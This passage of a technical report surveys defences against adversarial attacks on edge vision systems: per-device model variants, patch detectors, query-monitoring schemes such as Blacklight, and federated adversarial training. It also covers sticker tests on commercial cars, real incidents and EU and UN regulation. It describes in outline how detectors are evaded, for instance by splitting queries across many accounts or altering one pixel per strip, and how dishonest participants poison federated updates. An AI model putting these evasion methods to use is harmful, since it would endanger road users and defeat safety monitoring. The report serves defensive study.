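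The attacker in these tests used one surrogate at a time. Someone who knew about the pool could look for a change that fools several surrogates at once, much as expectation over transformation looks for one that works from many views. Qian and colleagues did not test this, and they do not report delays, although every picture makes two trips over the network before it is classified. The design could suit a factory with many cameras on one local network, but it is a poor fit for a car, which must keep recognising signs when it loses its connection.

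*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a pool of models that check a grid's measurements for falsified data. The system combines the models' decisions instead of choosing one model, so an attacker has to fool enough of them at once. However, each check takes several times the computation of a single model.

### A different model on every device

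A manufacturer can also give each device its own slightly different model, which adds no network delay. This is meant to stop an attacker from copying the model from one camera and using it to prepare attacks on all the others. In October 2026 one research group published two methods for this.

*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats each row of a layer's weights as a length multiplied by a direction. The row (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The paper's method, BMO, adds random noise to the largest entries of the direction, rescales the direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the row's original length. If the noise turns the direction into (0.6, 0.9), the new row is about (2.77, 4.16). This takes one quick calculation per device and no retraining. The change is meant to bend the decision boundary differently on each device without affecting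 ordinary answers.

On average, 68.7% of attacks prepared on one device failed on others, compared with 22.3% for the best existing defence. Accuracy on unaltered inputs fell by 1.1 percentage points. But the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the second device gave the exact label the attacker wanted, so a camera that read some other wrong speed limit would count as defended.

The second method, VeilNN, also adds, splits and merges layers. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker, and its figures are less impressive. On average, 49.2% of attacks failed. In the same tests, a network with random layers stopped at most 5.2% of attacks on the first try and 0.8% after ten tries, which matters because a sticker in front of a camera gets a new try with every frame.

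Both papers report that adversarial training stopped 0% of attacks, which seems to contradict its results elsewhere. The likely reason is the counting method. If the count included only inputs that had already fooled the captured device, an identical model on another device would fail on all of them, however robust it was. The figure is therefore no reason to abandon adversarial training, and a manufacturer could combine it with a different model variant on each device.

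The original model is the weak point of both methods. With VeilNN, attacks prepared on one captured device succeeded 45.5% of the time on others, but those prepared on the original succeeded 80.0% of the time. With BMO, only 46.0% of attacks from the original failed even at the strongest noise. An attacker who buys 16 devices might not have to steal the original, because averaging their weights would cancel about three quarters of the noise if it is independent on each device. VeilNN's changes to the layers should make the copies harder to align for averaging. The manufacturer also has to keep every variant on file, or its engineers will face the problem that DIVA exploits, an error that doesn't appear when they test the original.

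### Stopping patches before they reach the back end

Some cameras only collect pictures and leave classification to the back end. *EdgeShield* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts an adversarial patch detector on the device to stop it from sending attacked pictures.

The detector consists of the first two layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Each layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, and adversarial patches tend to produce unusually high values in them. The device averages the values across the channels at each grid position and discards the picture if the highest average is above a threshold. Zhong and colleagues set the threshold at 4.48 so that 95% of ordinary pictures pass, and they needed no examples of attacks to do so.

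In tests with patches that covered 6% of the picture and were made for five different classifiers, the detector reached an F-score of about 97.4–97.6% for every classifier. This score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. If half the test pictures contain a patch, 5% of the clean ones cause false alarms and the detector catches every patch, the score is 2 / (2 + 0.05), or 97.6%. The detector therefore caught nearly every patch, and false alarms account for nearly all of the shortfall. The choice of layers mattered, as detectors built from the early layers of some other networks scored only about 50–60% on the patches made for MobileNetV2.

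Outside the laboratory, hardly any pictures contain a patch, but 5% of those without one still fail the test. At 30 frames a second, the camera would discard 5,400 ordinary pictures an hour, probably in runs of consecutive frames.

Zhong and colleagues report that their detectors run 2.5 to 30 times as fast as the complete classifiers. The 30-fold figure comes from a single layer of MobileNetV2, which detected patches less reliably. The detector they recommend was 2.7 to 6.2 times as fast as VGG-16 and took 1.1 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, 9.5 on a desktop processor and 25.8 on an Apple M2 laptop chip. They did not time it on a typical edge device. Even the laptop's 25.8 milliseconds would be far too slow for Edge-TSR, but a camera that only collects pictures has more time.

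The detector has not been tested against an adaptive attack either. VGG-16 is public, so a patch designer could calculate the score and its gradient and penalise patches that score above the threshold. This penalty might weaken the patch, since high values in the early layers seem to be part of how patches work, but the size of the effect would have to be tested.

### Asking a larger model

The device can also answer easy cases itself and send doubtful ones to a larger model at the back end. The simplest rule is to send on any input where the device's confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.8.

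If the camera sends a 50-kilobyte picture over a 10-megabit-per-second link, sending takes 40 milliseconds. Travel both ways might take 30, and the larger model might need 20. The answer then arrives 90 milliseconds later than the device's own, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.3 metres in that time. If the device refers one input in ten, the average added delay is 9 milliseconds, but every doubtful input waits the full 90. The wait could be much longer on a congested link.

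A roadside camera can usually tolerate this delay. The rule's main weakness is that it relies on the device having low confidence when it is wrong, and an attacker can choose inputs on which it is confidently wrong. The black and white stickers on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign would have triggered a referral, because the classifier's confidence in the wrong label never exceeded 0.79. Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits mostly would not, since their network was highly confident in its errors. DIVA is a particular problem because the larger model would classify the input correctly, but the attack can make the compressed model too confident to trigger a referral.

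Random referrals would close part of this gap. Suppose the camera also refers a random 1% of its confident answers to the back end. At three decisions a second, a sticker that stays on a sign for a minute appears in 180 decisions, and the chance that at least one is referred is 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 84%. The attacker can't avoid this by raising the model's confidence. Random referral would catch a permanent sticker on a roadside sign, but would rarely help a car that passes the sign once.

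The larger model also has to make different mistakes from the small one. If both learned from the same pictures, an attack on the small model may well fool the larger one too, so their agreement is little evidence that a picture is safe. The device should also limit how many inputs it refers per minute, or an attacker could fill the link with pictures that look doubtful. It should reserve part of that limit for random referrals, so that they still get through during such an attack.

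### Noticing repeated, similar queries

A back end that answers queries can watch for the long runs of nearly identical pictures that attacks such as the Boundary Attack send.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built the first defence on this idea in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. For each picture an account submits, the service stores a compact description produced by a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar descriptions. It then calculates the average distance between each new picture's description and the 50 closest earlier ones. If that distance is too small, the service cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

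In tests, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. NES, an attack that estimates gradients, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one detection every 51 queries, the earliest possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. An attacker would therefore need hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial example. Disguising the queries, for instance by cropping each picture or changing its brightness, still led to at least a hundred detections.

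An attacker can avoid detection by spreading 14,720 queries over 300 accounts. Each account then sends 49 or 50, so the defence never has 50 earlier pictures from one account to compare with a new one. The defence therefore only forces the attacker to get 300 accounts. That may be enough if each account needs a payment card, but someone who has hijacked 1,000 cameras already has 1,000 accounts and needs only 15 queries from each. Similar defences against model theft have the same limit. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), one of them forced attackers to create up to 65 accounts to steal a model.

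*Blacklight* (2020) closes this gap by comparing each query with earlier queries from all users. It stores short fingerprints of parts of each picture, which are quick to compare. But a fixed camera also sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and stills from surveillance cameras. With Blacklight's default settings, 31% of the flagged queries in one set of tests and 42% in another were legitimate, and most of these were camera stills. Retuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then found only 54–67% of the attack queries. Lee and colleagues also evaded it by changing one pixel in each of the small strips it fingerprints.

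Their own method adds a second step. After finding a run of similar pictures, it tracks the model's confidence in the class it gave the first one. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence drifts, while in a still scene it should only fluctuate. A standard statistical test for dependence over time distinguishes the two cases. The method found at least 98% of the attack queries, and at most 9% of the queries it flagged were legitimate. On average it needed 20 queries to detect an attack on small images and 45 on larger ones.

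The main test shuffled the camera stills, which removed any gradual change between them. In a smaller test with 100 sequences of successive stills, the method raised no false alarms. Stills from a car driving towards a sign might be harder for the method to handle, because the model's confidence should rise steadily as the sign gets bigger.

Query monitoring can't detect an attack prepared on a surrogate model or on a camera the attacker has bought. It is therefore useful for protecting a shared back-end service, but it does almost nothing for a model that anyone can extract from a device.

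### Training together against attacks

Devices could also improve a shared model through federated learning, which Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*. Each device downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and sends only the changes to an edge server, which averages them into a new model. The process then repeats. In joint adversarial training, each device also trains on adversarially altered copies of its own images. A camera in the snow and one in a tunnel could then both contribute to a robust model without sending their images anywhere.

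Training a network with three million weights takes a lot of memory for a small device, and more than a microcontroller has. Training usually needs 32-bit numbers, and the device has to store each weight, its gradient and often a running average of earlier gradients. The three together take 36 megabytes. The device must also keep each layer's output until the backward pass has used it.

The PGD steps also take time. With seven steps per image, a device that needs 70 milliseconds for one forward and one backward pass would take over nine minutes to go through 1,000 images once, and it may have to stop monitoring the road meanwhile. Sending the model back and forth adds 24 megabytes per device per round, which comes to 2.4 gigabytes per device after 100 rounds, or 2.4 terabytes for a fleet of 1,000 cameras.

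The devices also lack the correct labels that adversarial training needs, because nobody has labelled the images a roadside camera captures. A device could use the model's own answers as labels, but that would reinforce the model's mistakes, including any caused by a real sticker.

Ferrag and colleagues' list of threats includes poisoning, Byzantine attacks (some participants send arbitrary updates) and Sybil attacks (one attacker poses as many participants). A single dishonest camera can reverse an averaged update by proposing a large enough change in the opposite direction. As with the features that vehicles share, taking the median instead would limit the damage but could also discard unusual data from an honest camera in the snow. The median fails once the attacker controls most of the participants, which a Sybil attack can achieve with fake devices.

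Robustness is especially easy to sabotage in this arrangement. A dishonest participant can train on unaltered images and claim to have attacked them. The resulting update looks normal and may raise accuracy on unaltered images, while making the model easier to fool. The server should therefore attack each new model, using labelled test images, before sending it out. Even then, every participant receives the current model and can use it to prepare white-box attacks.

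For a camera manufacturer, training at the back end, as in EI-MTD, is usually better. The devices can send a few unusual pictures for people to label, which costs far less than training on every device. Federated training is better when the data can't leave the device for legal or privacy reasons and the devices are as powerful as phones or vehicle computers.

### When the checks disagree

With every extra check, two answers may conflict or one may not arrive, so the designer has to decide in advance what the device does in each case. The following rules might be reasonable for the roadworks camera.

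| Situation | What the camera does |
|---|---|
| The device reads 80 and the back end reads 50 | Reports that it can't confirm the limit, and sends both answers and the picture to an operator |
| One model finds a stopped lorry and the other doesn't | Warns approaching cars to slow down, and asks an operator to look |
| The back end doesn't answer in time | Acts on the device's own answer, and marks the alert as unchecked |
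| The patch detector discards several frames in a row | Reports the lane as unknown instead of empty |
| Another machine's message fails authentication | Ignores the message, records it, and continues with its own data |

The cautious answer depends on the harm each error could do. A needless warning about a lorry slows traffic for a few minutes, while a missed lorry can kill someone, so either model should be able to trigger the warning. For the speed sign, neither model's answer is safe to broadcast, because telling drivers the wrong limit is worse than telling them nothing.

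A moving vehicle needs gradual responses, because stopping abruptly on a motorway is dangerous and forcing a car to brake may be what the attacker wants. It could first increase its distance from the car ahead, then slow down, and stop only once it has found a safe place.

Attackers can also trigger a fallback on purpose. For example, if the system closes a lane whenever a camera sees a suspicious sticker, an attacker can close the lane by putting one up. The operator can limit the damage by sending someone to check after a set time, and by requiring several clear frames before the camera returns to normal, so that it doesn't switch back and forth. The system should also count how often each camera falls back. A single camera that falls back every afternoon may have the sun in its lens, but if twenty cameras of the same model fall back within an hour, the operator should suspect an attack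 or a faulty update.

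## How much of the threat appears outside the laboratory

Every defence takes time, reduces accuracy or costs money, so the operator of the roadworks camera needs to know how likely an attack is. Researchers designed nearly all the attacks described so far and tested most of them on models they chose themselves. Far fewer researchers have tried them on products that anyone can buy.

### Tests on commercial cars

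Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, attacked the sign recognition of four cars on sale in the United States. They name five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but do not say which four they tested, to protect the manufacturers. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), which makes five pairs of car and sign.

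The researchers reproduced three published methods for designing stickers that hide a sign from a detector. One of them, RP2, is the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. They had no access to the cars' models, so they prepared each sticker on two public surrogate models, giving 30 combinations. They then drove towards each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

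The cars recognised unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The table compares these results with the methods' earlier success on academic models. Its last two columns come from a separate test in which the attacker knew the model.

| Method | Transfer rate its designers reported | Worked on the cars | Known model, average over single frames | Known model, if the system remembers signs |
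|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

An attack's success on one car is evidently a poor predictor of its success on another. FTE had the best published record, and its designers had reported fooling one unnamed commercial model, but it failed on every car tested. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports consistently misleading one commercial car.

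The overall success rate of 6.67% understates what a determined attacker could do. Someone who wants to fool a particular model of car can rent one, try all six stickers and keep whichever works. This would have succeeded for one of the five pairs of car and sign. Testing took a little over two hours per car.

Three runs per combination also leave a lot of uncertainty. A sticker that worked all three times could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that failed all three times could have a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by the five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

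### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

To find out why the attacks worked so poorly, the researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

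Suppose the approach to a sign consists of *m* moments, each long enough for the car to detect and memorise it, and an attack succeeds at moment *i* with probability fᵢ. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once:

P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

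If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. An average over single frames would give 50% for both. This difference is why the last column of the table is so much lower than the one before it. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and a car that remembers earlier detections needs only those few close frames to register the sign.

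SIB also includes a method for faking signs. Against a known model, it fooled only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but memory raised its success to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the real cars, so their low success rate doesn't show whether faked signs would fool those cars.

Memory can't fully explain the results on the cars, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers and the car that two stickers fooled had it. The attacks' ordinary failure to transfer from the surrogates probably explains much of the rest.

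The slow driving also made it easier for the cars to detect the sign. At 5 miles an hour, the last 30 metres take 13 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds at 30 miles an hour. If a sticker has an independent 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it hides the sign for the whole distance 5% of the time at the slower speed and 61% of the time at the faster one.

An attacker at the roadworks may want the camera to read 80 instead of 50, rather than to hide a sign or fake one. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but they point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. Edge-TSR replaces a locked label only on strong evidence, so the first confident reading, made from furthest away, matters most.

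### Cases outside research

Clear cases of an outsider using an optimised attack on a deployed edge system are hard to find. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight cases that others had presented as practical or real. Most were academic experiments or weaknesses reported to the company concerned.

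The clearest crime among the eight was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, which used face recognition to validate invoices. The fraudsters stole people's photos, animated them with deepfakes so that they responded like live faces, and obtained 77 million dollars with false invoices. The attack misled a deployed model, but it did so by imitating real faces, which would fool many people too, and not by exploiting the model's sensitivity to small changes. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints, or cryptographic keys issued in person, would have prevented much of the fraud.

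Stickers on roads have misled cars in demonstrations. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, mentions a March 2019 test on a closed course in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. In January 2020, researchers did something similar with projected images.

In August 2026 Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę"* (2026) reported on a Toyota Yaris covered in a pattern meant to confuse image recognition. The maker of the project, called noRecognition, claims that the car became hard for surveillance algorithms to classify. An independent test would have to run the patterned car and a plainly wrapped one past the same cameras at several distances, much as Liang and colleagues compared their patches with grey squares. A wrap that confuses one detector may also have no effect on another, as the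 old patterned shirts in their test photographs showed.

Simple interference is much better documented. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They needed no model, gradients or printer, and the cars behaved much as their designers intended, since a vehicle with something on its bonnet should probably stop. Covering a sign or a lens is just as easy. A more robust classifier wouldn't help against any of these, because either the camera has no usable picture or the system has correctly detected a problem. The remedies are the same cautious defaults used when a result is late or discarded.

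Simple tricks work on detectors in the security industry too. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a deep learning phishing detector that a security company had in use. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and human experts had to decide. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that fraudsters have used for decades and no sign that anyone had used gradients. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

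### The argument for leaving the model alone

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations have no immediate need for robust models. They compare the expected cost of errors with and without one. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust one handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all errors cost the same, the robust model pays off only when

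z < p × A

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it makes more errors overall than the standard model. This leaves out the extra training, which makes the robust model harder to justify.

The GuardAI report gives the accuracies of two CIFAR-10 networks with and without an attack. At those accuracies, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one only if more than about 14% of inputs are attacks, a far higher share than any roadside camera faces.

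However, if an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 0.16%, or about one input in 630. If someone attacks the roadworks camera for ten seconds a day, at three decisions a second, that affects 30 of its 259,200 daily decisions, and the hardened model is worth using if an attacked error is about 1,400 times as harmful as an ordinary one. A stopped lorry that the camera misses could well be that much worse than a misread sign, since voting over later frames usually corrects the misreading. The calculation therefore depends almost entirely on the rate of attacks and the harm each one does, and nobody has good data on the rate.

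Raff and colleagues suggest cheaper measures that make attacks succeed less often. An organisation can restrict who may query a model, retrain it every few months so that attacks prepared earlier stop working, add rules that don't rely on machine learning, and have people check a random sample of its answers. Checking a sample also limits how large *p* can be without anyone noticing. Restricting queries does nothing at the roadside, where anyone can put a sticker in front of the camera, but the other measures would work there.

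Their estimate that robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training is too high. Li and colleagues measured a roughly sevenfold increase with the standard method. Robust training still takes a lot of computation for a very large model, but for one small enough to run on a camera, the resulting loss of accuracy matters more.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so counting queries doesn't measure the time people spent. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the researchers reviewed from leading security conferences, only three included a cost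 in dollars.

Attackers also have to get past the whole system, not just the model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones stop most attacks before deep learning is used. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on image classifiers in the cloud work less well than published success rates of over 95% suggest. For intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks impractical, because outsiders can't see the model and the system isn't designed to answer their queries. It considers changes made without knowledge of the model the more realistic threat.

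Self-driving companies make the same point about signs like those in the CHAI experiments. Mobileye told Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, that such an attack would matter only if a vision-language model did all the sensing and control. Its own system decides whether to brake by a majority vote among camera, radar and LiDAR. Mobileye has a commercial interest in saying so, but a source at another self-driving company agreed that no production car yet depends on such a model alone.

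The vote works for obstacles, which all three sensors can detect, but not for the number on a speed sign, which only the camera can read. For signs, Mobileye relies on maps built from other vehicles' data, and its system gives less weight to a new sign that other cars haven't followed. But a genuine temporary sign at roadworks is also new, and a system that ignores it until other cars obey it will be wrong until then.

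### Replies to the argument

Apruzzese and colleagues are careful about what their search proves, and they call for better forensics because attackers may already be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it. The AI Incident Database includes only failures that someone notices and reports. A car that misses a stop sign without hitting anything leaves no record, and neither does a single misread sign from a camera that misreads many in the rain. If an engineer did investigate an attack like DIVA, they would find that the original model classified the stored picture correctly.

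The lack of reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare for some methods than for others. A sticker stays on the sign after a crash, where the police can photograph it and a road crew has to remove it. If people were regularly causing crashes with printed patterns, someone would probably have noticed by now. A laser, an ultrasonic loudspeaker or a false message from another vehicle leaves nothing at the scene, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that these attacks are rare.

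Attacks are also getting easier to build. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three methods they tested, with advice from the designers, because none had public code. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says the engineering takes much more effort than the optimisation. AI coding tools can now do much of that engineering, and the signs in the CHAI experiments needed only a few well-chosen words. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks eventually to become the easiest way in as ordinary security improves, and they want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

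The most important reply for edge devices is that many of them run the same software. Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks as impractical for the average organisation, since an attacker would first have to break into its computers. An attacker who wants to fool a camera on sale only has to buy one, and can then spread the effort of developing the attack over every camera running the same software. The same may be true of the car fooled by two stickers, as other cars of that model with the same software would probably miss the stop sign too.

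Raff and colleagues' own exceptions cover many of these cases. They say robust models are worth having when a motivated attacker can take the product home and study it. Their example is Cylance, an antivirus program. People studied it and worked out which text made it treat a file as harmless, and could then add that text to malicious files. Raff and colleagues also recommend robustness for governments and their suppliers, for banks, and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. A manufacturer that sells thousands of identical roadworks cameras to a road authority fits two of these descriptions, while the operator of a single camera with an unusual model, in a place where an error does little harm, fits none.

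### What official bodies ask for

CERT/CC published its note on this weakness in March 2020 and last updated it that June. Such notes usually describe a flaw in one company's product, but this one describes a flaw in a method and covers any neural network trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The note therefore names no vendor, and its severity score is zero only because the fields are blank. It estimates that finding a successful input takes from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing.

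CERT/CC knows of no complete solution. It recommends that developers train on adversarial inputs, test against known attacks, and surround the model with ordinary security measures so that one wrong answer can't do much damage. It also warns that cleaning the input or hiding the gradient doesn't work against an attacker who knows about the defence. Later results with purifiers and filters give little reason to revise that advice.

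Cars are subject to UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer can't get a vehicle type approved without a system for managing cybersecurity risks over the vehicle's whole life. It must assess the risks, test its protections, watch for attacks on vehicles on the road and report to the authorities at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes forged messages, such as false satellite-positioning signals, and interference with sensors. Adversarial examples are not on the list, but manufacturers must consider any other relevant risk. Vehicles must be able to supply data for investigating attempted attacks. If that data included the camera's pictures, it could help with the lack of evidence.

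Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names adversarial examples. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses affecting people's safety or rights. It requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err, but only "where appropriate", and it sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 15*, the solutions should suit the system's risks and context, and providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider could apparently meet the declaration requirement by reporting accuracy only on unattacked inputs.

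The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine learning research does. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in machine learning the term covers unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an attacker caused them. The Act places errors and faults under robustness and adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so a test report showing that a camera copes with rain and blur doesn't satisfy the clause on attacks.

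Article 15 was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed that date a few days beforehand, entering into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the management of road traffic. The roadworks camera probably belongs here.
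- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the safety laws in Annex I.

The second date applies only to section A of Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. Cars are in section B, and the Act leaves their detailed requirements to vehicle law, so Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly.

Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A camera installed at the roadworks in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting Article 15, although the original Act gave systems meant for public authorities a deadline of August 2030.
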